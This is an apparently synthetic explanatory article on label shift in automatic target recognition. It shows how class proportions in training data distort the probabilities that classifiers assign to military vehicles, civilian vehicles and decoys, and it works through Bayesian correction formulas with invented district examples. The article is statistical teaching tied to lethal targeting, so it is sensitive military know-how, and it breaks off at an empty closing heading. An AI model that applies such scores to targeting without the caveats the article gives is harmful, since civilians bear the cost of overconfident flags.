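# Label shift in target recognition: when the mix of military vehicles, civilian objects and decoys differs from the training data

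## What a target classifier reports and where the base rate enters

Automatic target recognition software finds and identifies objects such as vehicles, ships and aircraft in sensor data. Most current systems are classifiers that learn from examples. Engineers label images or signals of known objects by class, then adjust a mathematical model until its outputs agree with the labels. For a new object, the model returns one number per class, and people usually read these numbers as probabilities.

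A target classifier's probabilities depend on both what the object looks like and how common each class was in the training data. If the class proportions are different in the field, the probabilities are wrong, even if the objects in each class look just as they did in training. Statisticians call this change in proportions label shift, or prior shift.

The classes here are military vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys. A decoy is an object made or placed so that an observer mistakes it for a military vehicle or weapon. An object's class does not settle its legal status. In the law of armed conflict, a civilian object is any object that is not a military objective, so the term covers houses as well as cars. A civilian truck that carries ammunition may become a military objective while looking the same as before. Engineers also use "target" for whatever their sensor is pointed at, including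 family cars, but below it means an object that may be attacked.

### From a sensor reading to one score per class

Much of the published research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground in any weather, day or night. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the instrument sends out radar signals and receives their echoes from different angles, and how software combines these into an image in which each pixel holds the strength and timing of the returned signal. Researchers can discard the timing and keep a greyscale image of signal strength. The standard test collection for this work is MSTAR, a set of radar images that American defence laboratories made of ten vehicle types in the mid-1990s.

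A vehicle also shakes the ground, and a buried sensor can record the vibration. *Vehicle Classification Based on Seismic Signatures with Weighted Intrinsic Mode Functions* (2019) reports that wind disturbs vibration signals far less than sound recordings, although other environmental noise still interferes. Engineers commonly convert a recording into an image before classifying it. The literature review in *Seeing Sound* (2022) describes the usual method for sound, which is to compute the signal's energy at each frequency and moment and give the resulting grid to an image classifier. Researchers have extracted similar frequency features from vibration signals.

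In all these cases the classifier starts from a grid of numbers. A neural network passes the grid through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw number of any size for each class. A final step called softmax turns these into positive scores that add up to one by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, raw numbers of 2.0 for military vehicle, 1.0 for civilian vehicle and 0.1 for decoy become scores of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

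The division makes the scores sum to one for any input. A haystack belongs to none of the three classes, but it still gets three scores that sum to one, and one of them may be high. Jatho and Kroll (2022) make this point about target recognition in general in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the journal of the US Naval Institute. They argue that where no learned pattern applies, the system still gives guidance, but that guidance has no basis.

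### Why people read the score as a probability

The justification for treating a network's outputs as probabilities comes from how engineers train it, not from the outputs adding up to one. For each training example, they set the desired output to one for the true class and zero for the others. They then adjust the weights to minimize the average loss, which measures the gap between the actual and desired outputs.

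Suppose 100 training images look the same to the network, of which 70 show military vehicles and 30 show civilian ones. The network must give all 100 the same score *y* for "military vehicle". If the loss is the squared difference between the score and the label (1 for military, 0 for civilian), the total is 70(1 − *y*)² + 30*y*², which is smallest at *y* = 0.7. Cross-entropy, the more common loss today, uses the logarithm of the score and has its minimum at the same value. The best score for an image is therefore the share of military vehicles among the training images that look like it.

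Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short general proofs of this result for both costs, then tested it on artificial problems with known probabilities. Three different kinds of network, trained on 4,000 examples per class, produced outputs close to the true probabilities. The estimates were worse with only 1,000 examples per class or a much smaller network. They were also poorest for inputs that were rare in every class, because errors there add little to the average cost. Scores are therefore least reliable for objects unlike anything common in the training set.

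### Likelihood, base rate and posterior

Bayes' rule splits the probability that the network estimates into its ingredients:

p(class | image) = p(image | class) × p(class) ÷ p(image)

The posterior, p(class | image), is the probability that this object belongs to a class, given its image and the base rates. The likelihood, p(image | class), is the probability of this image for an object of that class. The base rate, p(class), also called the prevalence or the prior, is the share of that class among the objects the classifier is applied to, and so the probability of the class before seeing the image. The divisor p(image) is the same for every class and only makes the posteriors add up to one.

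Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example of the rule. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 1 percent of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would give one true positive and about ten false ones, so a person picked at random who tests positive has about a 9 percent chance of being ill.

Here the likelihood of a positive result is 100 percent for the sick and 1 percent for the healthy, the base rate is 0.1 percent and the posterior is 9 percent. The disease is much more common among people who come to the clinic with a telltale rash and a high fever, so for them the posterior after a positive result is higher, even with the same test.

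Radar engineers traditionally report only the likelihoods, which they call probability of detection and probability of false alarm. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) describes computing a posterior as controversial because it requires a prior, which is "merely a guess", and proposes a prior of 50 percent when one knows nothing. But 50 percent is a strong assumption, and in the medical example it raises the posterior from 9 percent to 99 percent.

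"Appearance" in the likelihood means the whole image, including the ground around the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on MSTAR images with the large central square containing the vehicle blanked out. The network still identified the right type from the surrounding ground 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. A network's likelihoods can therefore be good for images collected in one set of fields and poor for images collected elsewhere.

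### How the training set puts a base rate into the score

A neural network estimates the posterior directly, without multiplying a likelihood by a base rate, so the base rate is hard to see. But it still affects the score, as in the example of the 100 look-alike images. If the engineers had included twice as many civilian vehicles of every kind, the same appearance would have come up 70 times with a military vehicle and 60 times with a civilian one. The best score would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.54, with no change in how any vehicle looks.

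Richard and Lippmann put it in terms of Bayes' rule: each output implicitly contains the class's proportion in the training data as a multiplier. They also pointed to a simple check. Average the network's score for a class over all the training examples, and the result should be that class's share of the training set. (Because the base rate enters only as a multiplier, one can also take it out and put in another, which is the basis of the standard correction for label shift.)

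The training proportions act as an assumption about how common each class is, though the people who chose them usually didn't intend one. Daba, McIntosh and Mahalanobis (2023), in *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment*, note that builders conventionally train and test classifiers on the same number of examples per class, so with *K* classes every base rate is 1/*K*. For three classes, that means one third military vehicles, one third civilian vehicles and one third decoys, a mix that few real places are likely to have.

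There are good reasons to balance training data across classes. If 99 examples in 100 belong to one class, a model can reach 99 percent accuracy by always naming that class, while missing every one of the rare cases it was built to find. Target recognition researchers also like balanced data because it makes comparisons between vehicle types fair. Ramirez and colleagues left out some of the available MSTAR images for this reason, which gave them between 233 and 299 training images for each of eleven object types. For *ATRNet-STAR*, a newer radar collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) placed the vehicles in five kinds of scene, and they count the balanced samples among the collection's strengths. The experimental design determined how often a given bus appears in their data, so that frequency does not show how many such buses are on the road.

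Class proportions can be just as arbitrary in datasets that nobody tried to balance. One widely used collection of sound, vibration and infrared recordings comes from two types of military vehicle driven around a California test area in November 2001. *Seeing Sound* reports 209 entries for one type and 180 for the other. A classifier trained on these recordings would start from base rates of 54 and 46 percent, which reflect how a few vehicles drove around one site.

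MSTAR consists of military types and ATRNet-STAR of civilian ones, and neither has decoys as a class. Anyone training a classifier for all three has to combine sources and decide how much to take from each, which sets the base rates in the training data.

### Calibration and the confusion matrix

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies under the test conditions. Of the objects it scores at 0.8 for "military vehicle", about 80% should be military vehicles. Every test uses a particular mix of objects, so calibration on a balanced test set does not show that the classifier is calibrated on a different mix.

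Evidence that balancing the classes before training upsets calibration comes mostly from medicine and general statistics, where researchers often balance them even though they know the true proportions. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of balancing methods, reports that van den Goorbergh and colleagues tried three such methods in 2022 and found that all three led to strong overestimates of the rare class's probability. *Calibrate* (2022) reports that after balancing, predictions for the rare class became severely overconfident and those for the common class severely underconfident. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) adds that the damage grew steadily with the degree of oversampling (adding extra examples of the rare class). None of these studies used images of vehicles, but the multiplier in Bayes' rule does not depend on the subject matter, so there is little reason to expect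 radar images to be exempt.

The other common way to describe a classifier uses only the class it finally assigns, not the scores. Liu and colleagues name accuracy (the share of all objects classified correctly) and the confusion matrix as the field's main measures. A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each assigned class. The figures below are invented, and each row gives percentages of the objects in that true class.

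| True class | Assigned: military vehicle | Assigned: civilian vehicle | Assigned: decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicle | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Civilian vehicle | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| Decoy | 30 | 5 | 65 |

Recall is the share of military vehicles that the classifier flags as military, here 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of civilian objects it flags as military, here 5 percent. It also flags 30 percent of decoys as military. Each figure comes from a single row, so it does not depend on the number of objects in the other classes.

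Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are military vehicles, and it is the figure that matters to someone looking at a flagged object. Calculating it takes the whole first column, so it depends on the number of objects in each class. With 100 objects of each class, the classifier flags 125, of which 90 are military vehicles, so precision is 72 percent. Daba and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule relates these quantities. Precision equals recall times the base rate, divided by the share of all objects that the classifier flags. Here that is (0.90 × 1/3) ÷ (125/300) = 0.72.

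A classifier can have a low false-alarm rate and still have poor precision. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, police ran face-recognition software on about 170,000 people. According to Scientific American, it flagged 2,470 people, of whom 2,297 were false matches. The false-alarm rate was about 1.4 percent and the precision was 7 percent.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of objects, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing that mix. Jatho and Kroll discuss an American general who expected a recognition algorithm to beat the 90 percent that a gunner might need on flash cards. They object that such rates come from limited experiments and do not show that a system is ready for use. Their reasons include deception and damaged equipment, and the mix of objects on the flash cards should be added to them.

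*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines label shift as a change in the class proportions while the distribution of appearances within each class stays the same. Its example is a machine that has fewer faults after a new maintenance policy. Similarly, an army might pull most of its vehicles out of a district and leave its decoys and the local traffic behind. If every remaining object looked as its class did in training, each row of the confusion matrix would still hold, but the scores would be wrong because they would still reflect the base rates in the training data.

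## The error that label shift puts into the probabilities

Here p denotes a probability in training conditions and q the same probability in conditions of use. Under label shift, the base rates q(class) and p(class) differ for some classes, but the likelihoods q(image | class) and p(image | class) are equal for every class and image. A district where tanks are rarer than in the training data meets the condition on base rates, but it meets the condition on likelihoods only if its tanks, cars and decoys each produce the same distribution of images as those in the training data.

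Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, explain in causal terms when this is a natural assumption. The setting determines how common each class is, the class produces the appearance, and the setting has no other influence on the appearance. A disease produces the same symptoms in a town where it is rare as in a town where it is common. Likewise, a truck's metal body produces its radar echo, and the echo does not depend on how many other trucks are in the district. (Snow, mud or a different sensor would break the assumption, and the next section deals with such cases.)

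Changes in the mix are common. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Class Balance under Class-Prior Change by Distribution Matching* (2012) includes a test on ground-vibration recordings of military vehicles, where it calls a change of base rates "inevitable" because different vehicles pass by day and by night. The classifier learned from equal numbers of three classes (two types of vehicle and background noise), and the test used a mix of 60, 10 and 30 percent.

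Some writers use the term more loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the definition above but illustrates it with a new class that appears after training. This is a harder problem, because a network that was never trained on decoys has not learned what they look like, and changing the base rates cannot make it recognize one.

### Deriving the correction

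Bayes' rule holds in both settings. In conditions of use it reads:

q(class | image) = q(image | class) × q(class) ÷ q(image)

The classifier supplies p(class | image), the posterior under training conditions. Turning Bayes' rule around for the training conditions gives the likelihood:

p(image | class) = p(class | image) × p(image) ÷ p(class)

Under label shift this likelihood is also the likelihood in use, so it can go straight into the upper line:

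q(class | image) = p(class | image) × [q(class) ÷ p(class)] × [p(image) ÷ q(image)]

The last bracket contains no class. It is the same number for military vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys, so one can leave it out and rescale the results at the end to add up to one. The other bracket is the class weight, w(class), which is the base rate in use divided by the base rate in training. The correction is then:

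q(class | image) = w(class) × p(class | image) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all classes)

The formula multiplies each score by its class weight, then divides each product by the sum of the products. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) derives it in this way. The usual reference for it is *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002).

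The correction needs only the network's scores. Engineers who have the raw numbers that go into softmax can instead add the natural logarithm of each class weight to that class's number. Softmax raises *e* to the power of the raw number, so adding a logarithm before it has the same effect as multiplying after it. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) credits Menon and colleagues with showing that this gives the best possible classifier under label shift, and notes that with two classes it amounts to moving the threshold.

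With two classes, the formula is easiest to use as odds. Odds are the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds in use equal the classifier's odds multiplied by the ratio of the two class weights. Flores and colleagues split this into two steps. They first divide the classifier's odds by the training odds, which gives the odds as they would be if the classes were equally common. They then multiply the result by the odds of the classes in use.

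If the training data was balanced, the training odds are 1 to 1 and dividing by them changes nothing. For example, a balanced classifier might give an object a score of 0.9 for "military vehicle", which is odds of 9 to 1. Where one object in ten is a military vehicle, multiplying by the base-rate odds of 1 to 9 gives a corrected probability of 50 percent. Where one object in a hundred is a military vehicle, the corrected probability is about 8 percent.

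### One thousand objects

This example uses invented figures for a better classifier than the one in the confusion matrix above, trained on equal numbers of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys. It flags 90 percent of military vehicles, 2 percent of civilian vehicles and 10 percent of decoys as military. In a test on 100 objects of each class, it would produce 90 + 2 + 10 = 102 flags, of which 90, or 88 percent, would be right. If it is calibrated on this equal mix, it gives each flag a 0.88 probability of being right.

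In a district with 1,000 objects, the classifier might face 20 military vehicles, 900 civilian vehicles and 80 decoys. Objects of each class look the same as they did in training, so the classifier flags the same share of each class as it did then. It flags 18 military vehicles, 18 civilian vehicles and 8 decoys, or 44 objects in all. Only 41 percent of the flags are correct. Another 41 percent are civilian vehicles and 18 percent are decoys.

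The formula gives the same answer using only the shares from the test and the two sets of base rates, so no one has to count the objects in the district.

| | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Decoys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of class flagged | 90% | 2% | 10% | |
| Share of flags in training conditions | 0.882 | 0.020 | 0.098 | 1 |
| Objects in use | 20 | 900 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Flags in use | 18 | 18 | 8 | 44 |
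| **Share of flags in use, by counting** | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.182 | 1 |
| Base rate in training | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Base rate in use | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Class weight | 0.06 | 2.70 | 0.24 | |
| Class weight × share of flags in training | 0.0529 | 0.0529 | 0.0235 | 0.1294 |
| **Share of flags in use, by formula** | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.182 | 1 |

The derivation was for a single image, but "flagged" describes a group of images. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove that the formula also holds for any group defined by the classifier's output, such as all objects with scores in a certain range. The total in the table, 0.1294, is the share of objects flagged in use (4.4 percent) divided by the share flagged in training conditions (34 percent). This is the quantity that the derivation left out and restored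 by rescaling.

The odds form shows why a flagged object is as likely to be a military vehicle as a civilian one. A flag is 45 times as likely for a military vehicle as for a civilian one (90 percent against 2 percent), but the district has 45 civilian vehicles for every military one, so the two factors cancel.

Merging civilian vehicles and decoys into one "not military" class would be a mistake, because label shift would not hold for the merged class. Its likelihood changes with its mix of decoys and civilian vehicles, even if neither part changes. In training, half of the class was decoys, and the classifier flagged 6 percent of it. In the district, only 8 percent of it is decoys, and the classifier flags 2.7 percent. The two-class correction would therefore give a flag a 23 percent chance of being right, when the true chance is 41 percent. In another district, with more decoys than civilian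 vehicles, the correction could overstate the chance instead.

The scores of objects that the classifier does not flag are wrong too. In training conditions, 10 of the 198 unflagged objects are military vehicles, or 5 percent. In the district, 2 of 956 are, or 0.2 percent. Adding up the uncorrected probabilities for all 1,000 objects (0.88 for each of the 44 flagged objects and 0.05 for each of the others) would give an estimate of about 87 military vehicles, more than four times the real number. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) describes the general pattern, in which a model on average overestimates the probabilities of some classes and underestimates those of others after class proportions change.

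The correction can also magnify small errors. If the test that gave 2 percent was slightly off, and the share of civilian vehicles flagged is really 1 or 3 percent, the share of flags that are right would be 89 or 87 percent in training conditions but 51 or 34 percent in the district. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that, with the right class weights, an error in the training probabilities can grow by at most twice the ratio of the largest class weight to the smallest. The ratio here is 2.70 ÷ 0.06 = 45, so the limit allows up to 90-fold growth. The more the mix in the field differs from the training mix, the better one has to know the classifier's behaviour on the classes that are common in the field.

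### What changes and what does not

Sipka and colleagues note that label shift leaves the confusion matrix unchanged, so recall and the false-alarm rates are the same in the test and in the district.

For the same reason, the ROC curve for military versus civilian vehicles stays the same under label shift. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold on the score. Engineers often summarize it by the area underneath, which is 1 for a classifier that scores every military vehicle above every civilian one and 0.5 for guessing. A curve that compares military vehicles with everything else can change if the mix within "everything else" changes, as the false-alarm rate did when it fell from 6 to 2.7 percent.

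Precision falls from 88 percent in the test to 41 percent in the district, but overall accuracy rises in this example. The classifier is right when it flags a military vehicle or leaves any other object unflagged. It is right about 278 of 300 objects in the test (93 percent) and 972 of 1,000 in the district (97 percent). A device that never flagged anything would be right about 98 percent of the objects in the district.

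So a classifier can do well in testing and badly in the field even if the test was sound and the classifier has not changed. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical competition in which 11 teams' software looked for early cancerous changes in images of the gullet. The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with such changes. The organizers set each system's threshold so that it caught 90 percent of the abnormal images. The winning system had an area under the ROC curve of 0.920, but only 32 percent of the images it flagged were abnormal.

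The organizers then resampled the test images to a ratio of 100 normal images to one abnormal image, which they consider realistic for routine check-ups. The winner's precision fell to 3.5 percent, and no team reached 4 percent. The odds form gives nearly the same figure. The earlier precision of 32 percent means odds of 0.47. Resampling cut the odds of an abnormal image from 0.139 to 0.01, and reducing 0.47 by the same factor gives a precision of 3.3 percent. Resampling whole images does not change how each class looks, so this was pure label shift, but in a real clinic other things would change too.

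Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) why the usual test doesn't reveal the problem. When developers split one collection at random into training and test examples, both parts come from the same population, so the test set shares the training set's proportions.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured how label shift affects calibration. They trained networks on 30 medical image tasks, tested them on balanced data, and then drew new test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. The calibration error generally grew as the class mix moved away from balance. A correction based on the new base rates kept the error close to zero throughout.

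Label shift can also change which class is the best guess. People usually choose the class with the highest score, which gives the fewest errors only if the scores are true posteriors for the conditions of use. The object from the previous section had scores of 0.66 for military vehicle, 0.24 for civilian vehicle and 0.10 for decoy. Correcting them with the district's class weights gives probabilities of about 6, 91 and 3 percent, so the best guess changes from military to civilian vehicle. In the experiments by Godau and colleagues, choosing the top class from corrected scores reduced the share of wrong decisions by an average of 25 percent, compared with choosing from uncorrected ones. Thresholds they had tuned on balanced data did not carry over to the new mixes.

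With three classes, a single threshold on the military score cannot replace the correction. Suppose two objects both have a military score of 0.60. The first has 0.38 for civilian vehicle and 0.02 for decoy, and the second has 0.02 for civilian vehicle and 0.38 for decoy. In the district, their corrected probabilities of being military are 3 percent and 20 percent, because a civilian vehicle is a far more likely alternative there than a decoy. The uncorrected military score ranks them equally because it does not reflect how the remaining 0.40 is split between the other two classes.

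The error is smaller when the classes separate well, and Dockès and colleagues note that correcting it may then have little effect. If the classifier flagged only 0.02 percent of civilian vehicles and 0.1 percent of decoys, precision would be 99.9 percent in training conditions and still 98.6 percent in the district. Reported gains from correcting real classifiers are often moderate. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Latinne, 2001) reports a 5.8 percent increase in the rate of correct classification when labelling maps from remote-sensing data. Sipka and colleagues report a gain of 3.4 percent in identifying plant species. Both figures are for overall accuracy, which can be high even when the probability of a rare class has a large error.

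### Why retraining on balanced data leaves the error in place

When a classifier does badly in the field, retraining it on a new set that is also balanced will leave a base rate of one third for each class in its scores, however many examples the set holds. Dockès and colleagues say that dataset shift in general is not a small-sample problem, and that more data from the same sources will not correct it.

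Retraining can still raise precision. If it cuts the share of civilian vehicles that are flagged from 2 percent to 1 percent, precision in the district rises from 41 to 51 percent. But the new classifier would then assign a probability of 89 percent to a flag, which is still far too high.

Ordinary recalibration doesn't solve the problem either. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by one constant to make the scores more or less extreme. Equal raw numbers stay equal, so an object with even odds between "military" and "civilian" keeps them, although in the district its odds should become 1 to 45. Godau and colleagues found temperature scaling insufficient for this reason and added a separate adjustment for each class, fitted with examples weighted by the class weights.

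Retraining works if the engineers draw the training examples in the proportions found in use. Sipka and colleagues compare this with reweighting the scores, and point out that retraining must be repeated for every new set of base rates. The formula, by contrast, can adjust one set of scores for any number of districts. Both approaches require knowing the new base rates, and a later section explains how to estimate them.

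The formula also has to divide by the right training base rate. Suppose engineers collect nine civilian vehicles for every military one, then repeat the military images until the two classes are equal. The scores then reflect a military base rate of 50 percent, but the share in the collected data was 10 percent. Using 10 percent in the formula overstates the odds of "military vehicle" by a factor of nine. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) cautions that even the proportions used in training need not equal the base rates implicit in the model. Richard and Lippmann's check, which compares the average score for a class with its share of the training data, can reveal a mismatch.

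A model that was not trained on the task, such as a general-purpose image model asked to sort vehicles, has no training proportions to use in the correction. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) concludes that the correction must instead use the model's own implicit base rates. It also notes that if any classifier gives the true class a probability of exactly zero, no class weight can raise that probability.

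### When military vehicles are more common than in training

If military vehicles make up a larger share of objects in the field than in the training set, the error runs the other way, and the scores for "military vehicle" are too low. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the simplest case, with two equally common classes in training and one of them rising to 80 percent in use. They looked at objects with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 for that class. About half of these would belong to it if the classifier were still calibrated, but by the odds form their true probabilities range from 73 to 86 percent.

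In an assembly area with 700 military vehicles, 200 civilian vehicles and 100 decoys, the classifier from the worked example flags 630, 4 and 10 of them respectively, so 98 percent of its flags are right. It still gives each flagged object an 88 percent chance of being military. The error is larger for the unflagged objects. The classifier gives each of them a 5 percent chance of being military, but 70 of the 356, or 20 percent, are military. It also gives each a 45 percent chance of being a decoy, when only 25 percent are decoys.

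An underconfident score, which understates the chance that an object is military, can still endanger civilians because of what operators learn from it. Operators who spend weeks in the assembly area would find that nearly every flag is right, and could reasonably come to treat 88 percent as close to certainty. If the military vehicles then leave and ordinary traffic returns, the display would still show 88 percent for each flag, but in a mix like that of the first district, 59 percent of the flagged objects would be civilian vehicles or decoys.

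## Changes in prevalence that are not pure label shift

The correction is exact only if each class produces the same distribution of images in use as it did in training. The season, the sensor, the makes of vehicle or the labelling rule may change along with the mix of objects. The corrected probability is then wrong even if the base rates are right, and it still looks like an ordinary probability.

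### Why label shift is a natural assumption for vehicles

One can split the joint probability of an image and a class in two ways:

p(image, class) = p(image | class) × p(class) = p(class | image) × p(image)

The factorizations p(class) p(image | class) and p(image) p(class | image) are both always valid, but they differ in which factors are likely to stay the same when the setting changes. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that this depends on the direction of causation. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. In one of their examples, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the hand movement, which produces the image. If people start writing more 7s, each 7 still looks the same, so p(image | class) stays fixed while p(class | image) changes.

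Recognizing a vehicle from its radar echo infers a cause from its effect, since the type of vehicle affects the echo. Predicting breakdowns from a truck's load goes from cause to effect, because the load affects the chance of a breakdown. If heavier trucks start using a road, breakdowns become more common, but the chance of one at any given load stays the same. Multiplying a correct estimate of that chance by a class weight would therefore make it wrong.

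Schölkopf and colleagues assume this independence without proving it. They also assume that no third factor influences both the cause and the effect, but in war there are many such factors. An offensive, for example, can bring more tanks into a district and also leave them covered with mud and netting. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, give a similar case from medicine. Disease prevalence is the textbook example of label shift, but during the COVID-19 epidemic the treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus itself changed along with the share of positive cases.

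### Telling label shift from other changes

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies changes by which of the four probabilities above stay the same. In label shift, the likelihoods stay the same. A damaged sensor or different light changes the likelihoods of every class, whether or not the base rates change. If the mix of types within one class changes, only that class's likelihood changes. The meaning of a label can also change, so that the same image now belongs to a different class.

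A class may also be missing from the training data, which researchers call open-set label shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and cats that has to label a monkey as a dog or a cat.

The way people collected the training data often shows which change to expect. Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with software that estimates tumour size from a scan. If researchers discard noisy scans, they select on the image alone, and the relation between image and tumour size stays valid. If they tend to leave out patients who received a low dose of contrast agent, the relation changes, because the dose also affects how the scan looks. Radar data collected from a single viewing angle have the second problem, since the angle affects the image as the dose does.

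### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021 Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view, then several missiles in data from another sensor looking almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence, and he blamed the training data.

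Label shift alone could produce these two figures. If the odds of an object being a missile were 27 times lower than in training, a success rate of 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) would fall to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3). A classifier trained on equal numbers of missiles and other objects would show this gap where one object in 28 was a missile.

The reported details point to a cause other than a change in base rates. The sensor and the viewing angle both changed, and both affect what a missile looks like. The number of missiles also went up, which would, if anything, have raised their base rate and made the scores too low. But Defense One does not report how many other objects were in either dataset, so a change in base rates may have contributed. The failure also cannot be attributed to the viewing angle alone, because the sensor changed at the same time. Testers could have separated the causes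 by changing one thing at a time and measuring recall, which label shift does not change. Simpson's "accurate" could mean recall, precision or overall accuracy.

A later article in Military Times describes the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", which suggests a failure in the field, but Defense One describes a test on data from a second sensor. Training on overhead images could have taught the program what a missile looks like from that angle, which the class weights used to correct label shift could not. Defense One cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who attributes such failures to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Armies find this hard to fix because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

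### Five changes in one district

The district in the previous section had 20 military vehicles, 900 civilian vehicles and 80 decoys. The classifier flagged 90, 2 and 10 percent of them respectively, and the correction correctly gave each flag a 41 percent chance of being a military vehicle. The table below changes one thing at a time, again with invented figures. The correction always receives the exact new base rates of the classes the classifier knows, so any gap between the last two columns comes from the objects, not from a bad estimate of the mix.

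| Change | Objects: military / civilian / decoy | Flags: military / civilian / decoy | True share of flags that are military | Share according to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many civilian vehicles of the same kinds | 20 / 1,800 / 80 | 18 / 36 / 8 | 29% | 29% |
| Tractors replace many saloon cars | 20 / 900 / 80 | 18 / 81 / 8 | 17% | 41% |
| Decoys absent from training | 20 / 900 / 80 | 18 / 18 / 56 | 20% | 50% |
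| Decoys of a new make | 20 / 900 / 80 | 18 / 18 / 40 | 24% | 41% |
| Fighting brings more military vehicles and camouflage | 100 / 820 / 80 | 45 / 16 / 8 | 65% | 79% |

Extra civilian cars of the same kinds are pure label shift, and the correction still works. It would start to fail if the cars stood so close together that they hid parts of one another, because each car would then look different to the sensor.

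The tractor row assumes that 5 percent of the civilian vehicles in the training data were tractors, and that the classifier flags 21 percent of tractors but only 1 percent of other civilian vehicles. Together these give the 2 percent measured in the test. In the district, 40 percent of the civilian vehicles are tractors, so the classifier flags 9 percent of the class. Because the base rate of civilian vehicles has not changed, the correction makes no adjustment, and a flag looks more than twice as reliable as it is.

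González and colleagues describe the same problem in counting plankton. Biologists group many species into a few broad classes, and when a class becomes more common, often only one species in it has multiplied. If they counted each species separately, this would be ordinary label shift. Likewise, giving tractors and other civilian vehicles separate class weights would bring the corrected figure down to the true 17 percent. But this requires training data that labels tractors separately and includes enough of them to measure how often the classifier flags them. A test on 100 civilian vehicles would include only five tractors. If the classifier flagged one of them, the true rate could easily be 5 percent or 50 percent.

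In the third row, the classifier was trained on only two classes, military and civilian, and flags 70 percent of the decoys because they look more like military vehicles than like cars. The decoys have no class weight because the formula would have to divide by their base rate in training, which was zero. Dockès and colleagues make the same point with a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which reweighting cannot make representative of a population that includes women.

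Some methods can estimate the share of an unseen class, but only under certain conditions. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) assumes that every known class looks the same as it did in training, though its proportion may change. The new class must also differ in some way from the known ones. If decoys looked exactly like tanks, 20 tanks and 80 decoys would produce the same images as 100 tanks, and no calculation could tell the two cases apart. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions that are enough to identify a new class under label shift are no longer enough when the known classes also change in other ways.

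A classifier that reports uncertainty about unfamiliar objects would help with some unseen classes. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* recommends this for cases such as a realistic picture of a person on an advertising board, which a system might take for a pedestrian. Decoys, like that picture, are made to resemble a known class, so the classifier may well give them a high score instead of reporting uncertainty.

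When a new make of decoy replaces the old one, the training data still includes a decoy class, but its likelihood is out of date. The table assumes that the classifier flags half of the new decoys, compared with 10 percent of the old. The corrected odds of military against civilian stay right whatever happens to the decoys, because they depend only on the likelihoods and base rates of those two classes. In the district the true odds are 18 to 18, and the correction also gives even odds. However, it assigns the wrong share of the total to decoys. The military-civilian odds stay right only for images of a kind that occurred in training, because the scores for unfamiliar images can be almost anything.

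When camouflage spreads with the fighting, the base rate and the likelihood change together. In the last row there are five times as many military vehicles, but the classifier's recall has halved to 45 percent. The correction puts the probability that a flagged object is military at 79 percent when it is 65 percent, and the probability that an unflagged object is military at about 1 percent when it is 6 percent. Estimating the number of military vehicles from the number of flags, using the old recall, would give about 49 instead of 100.

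### When identical images carry different labels

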